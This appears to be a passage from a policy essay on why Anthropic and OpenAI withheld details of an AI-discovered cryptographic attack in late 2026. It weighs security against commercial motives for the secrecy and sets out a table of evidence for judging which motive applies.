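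The partial silence did some harm too. According to Johnson, people online speculated that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who told people not to hoard food. But naming the algorithms would have told attackers where to look before most organizations could replace them. The companies and the government had to choose between these harms, and outsiders can't judge the choice without knowing how easy the attack would be to rediscover.

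### Telling the motives apart

A company can keep a method secret for several reasons at once, so outsiders can't tell from its silence alone which ones apply. It may want to keep the method from rivals, stop attackers from using it, avoid giving a future plaintiff evidence that it knew of a danger, or hide an embarrassing result, as some scientists said DeepMind did with its models' weaknesses.

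The cryptography case shows how closely the safety and commercial reasons for secrecy can overlap. The "methods" that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding could include both the mathematics of the attack and the way their researchers got a model to find it. Attackers would want the mathematics, while rivals would want the research technique, which a company would keep secret even if the result had been harmless.

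The best evidence of a company's motive is often how it treats similar findings that pose less danger. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on the lattice-based methods behind two of the new post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said this result had no practical consequences for today's systems, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

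All four findings, including the one announced in December, came from the same kind of research at Anthropic. Publishing any of them would have helped rivals to some extent, yet the company withheld only the one that affected systems in use. This suggests that it did so for security reasons, although there are only four cases and Anthropic chose which ones to announce.

The table lists other facts that would help an outsider and whether they were present in December.

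| Accompanying fact | What it suggests | The December statement |
|---|---|---|
| The company told an authority before the public | Embarrassment is less likely, but competition remains possible | Yes |
| It publishes similar findings that are harmless | Security | Yes, at Anthropic |
| It takes costly steps that fit the danger | The company believes its own warning | Yes, both companies are replacing their own encryption years early |
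| Someone with access confirms the finding | The finding is real | Yes, but not its severity |
| It withholds only what an attacker could use | Security | Partly, since it also withholds the dates |
| It commits to publishing once the danger has passed | Security | No |

A company that keeps a finding from the public but reports it to a government may still be protecting a competitive advantage, because it can share a trade secret in confidence without losing it. The report is also weaker evidence of the company's motives when the law requires it, as some confidential reporting rules now do, since a company with something to hide would have to file it too.

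The steps that require more work are more convincing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but they moved the deadline forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A company that only wanted publicity would be less likely to take on that work. But the US government was urging everyone to hurry, and six other large technology companies joined the two in supporting that effort on 2 December, so Anthropic and OpenAI might have sped up without discovering anything themselves.

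The missing dates are harder to explain. An attacker couldn't break an algorithm by learning that researchers found a flaw in, say, August. There could be a security reason to withhold the dates, since they might help a foreign laboratory work out which generation of models is strong enough to find the flaw. But the dates would also help rivals judge how far ahead the unreleased models are, and let outsiders check the companies' assurance that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Public information doesn't show which of these explains the omission.

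A commitment to publish later would help most in judging why the companies are withholding the mathematics. If the reason is security, it should weaken as organizations replace the affected algorithms. It won't disappear at once, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read when they can, according to the NSA. But the companies could promise to publish the attack after a fixed period, or let an independent group of cryptographers decide when it is safe. If they still kept it secret long after the old algorithms were out of use, competition would become the more likely explanation.
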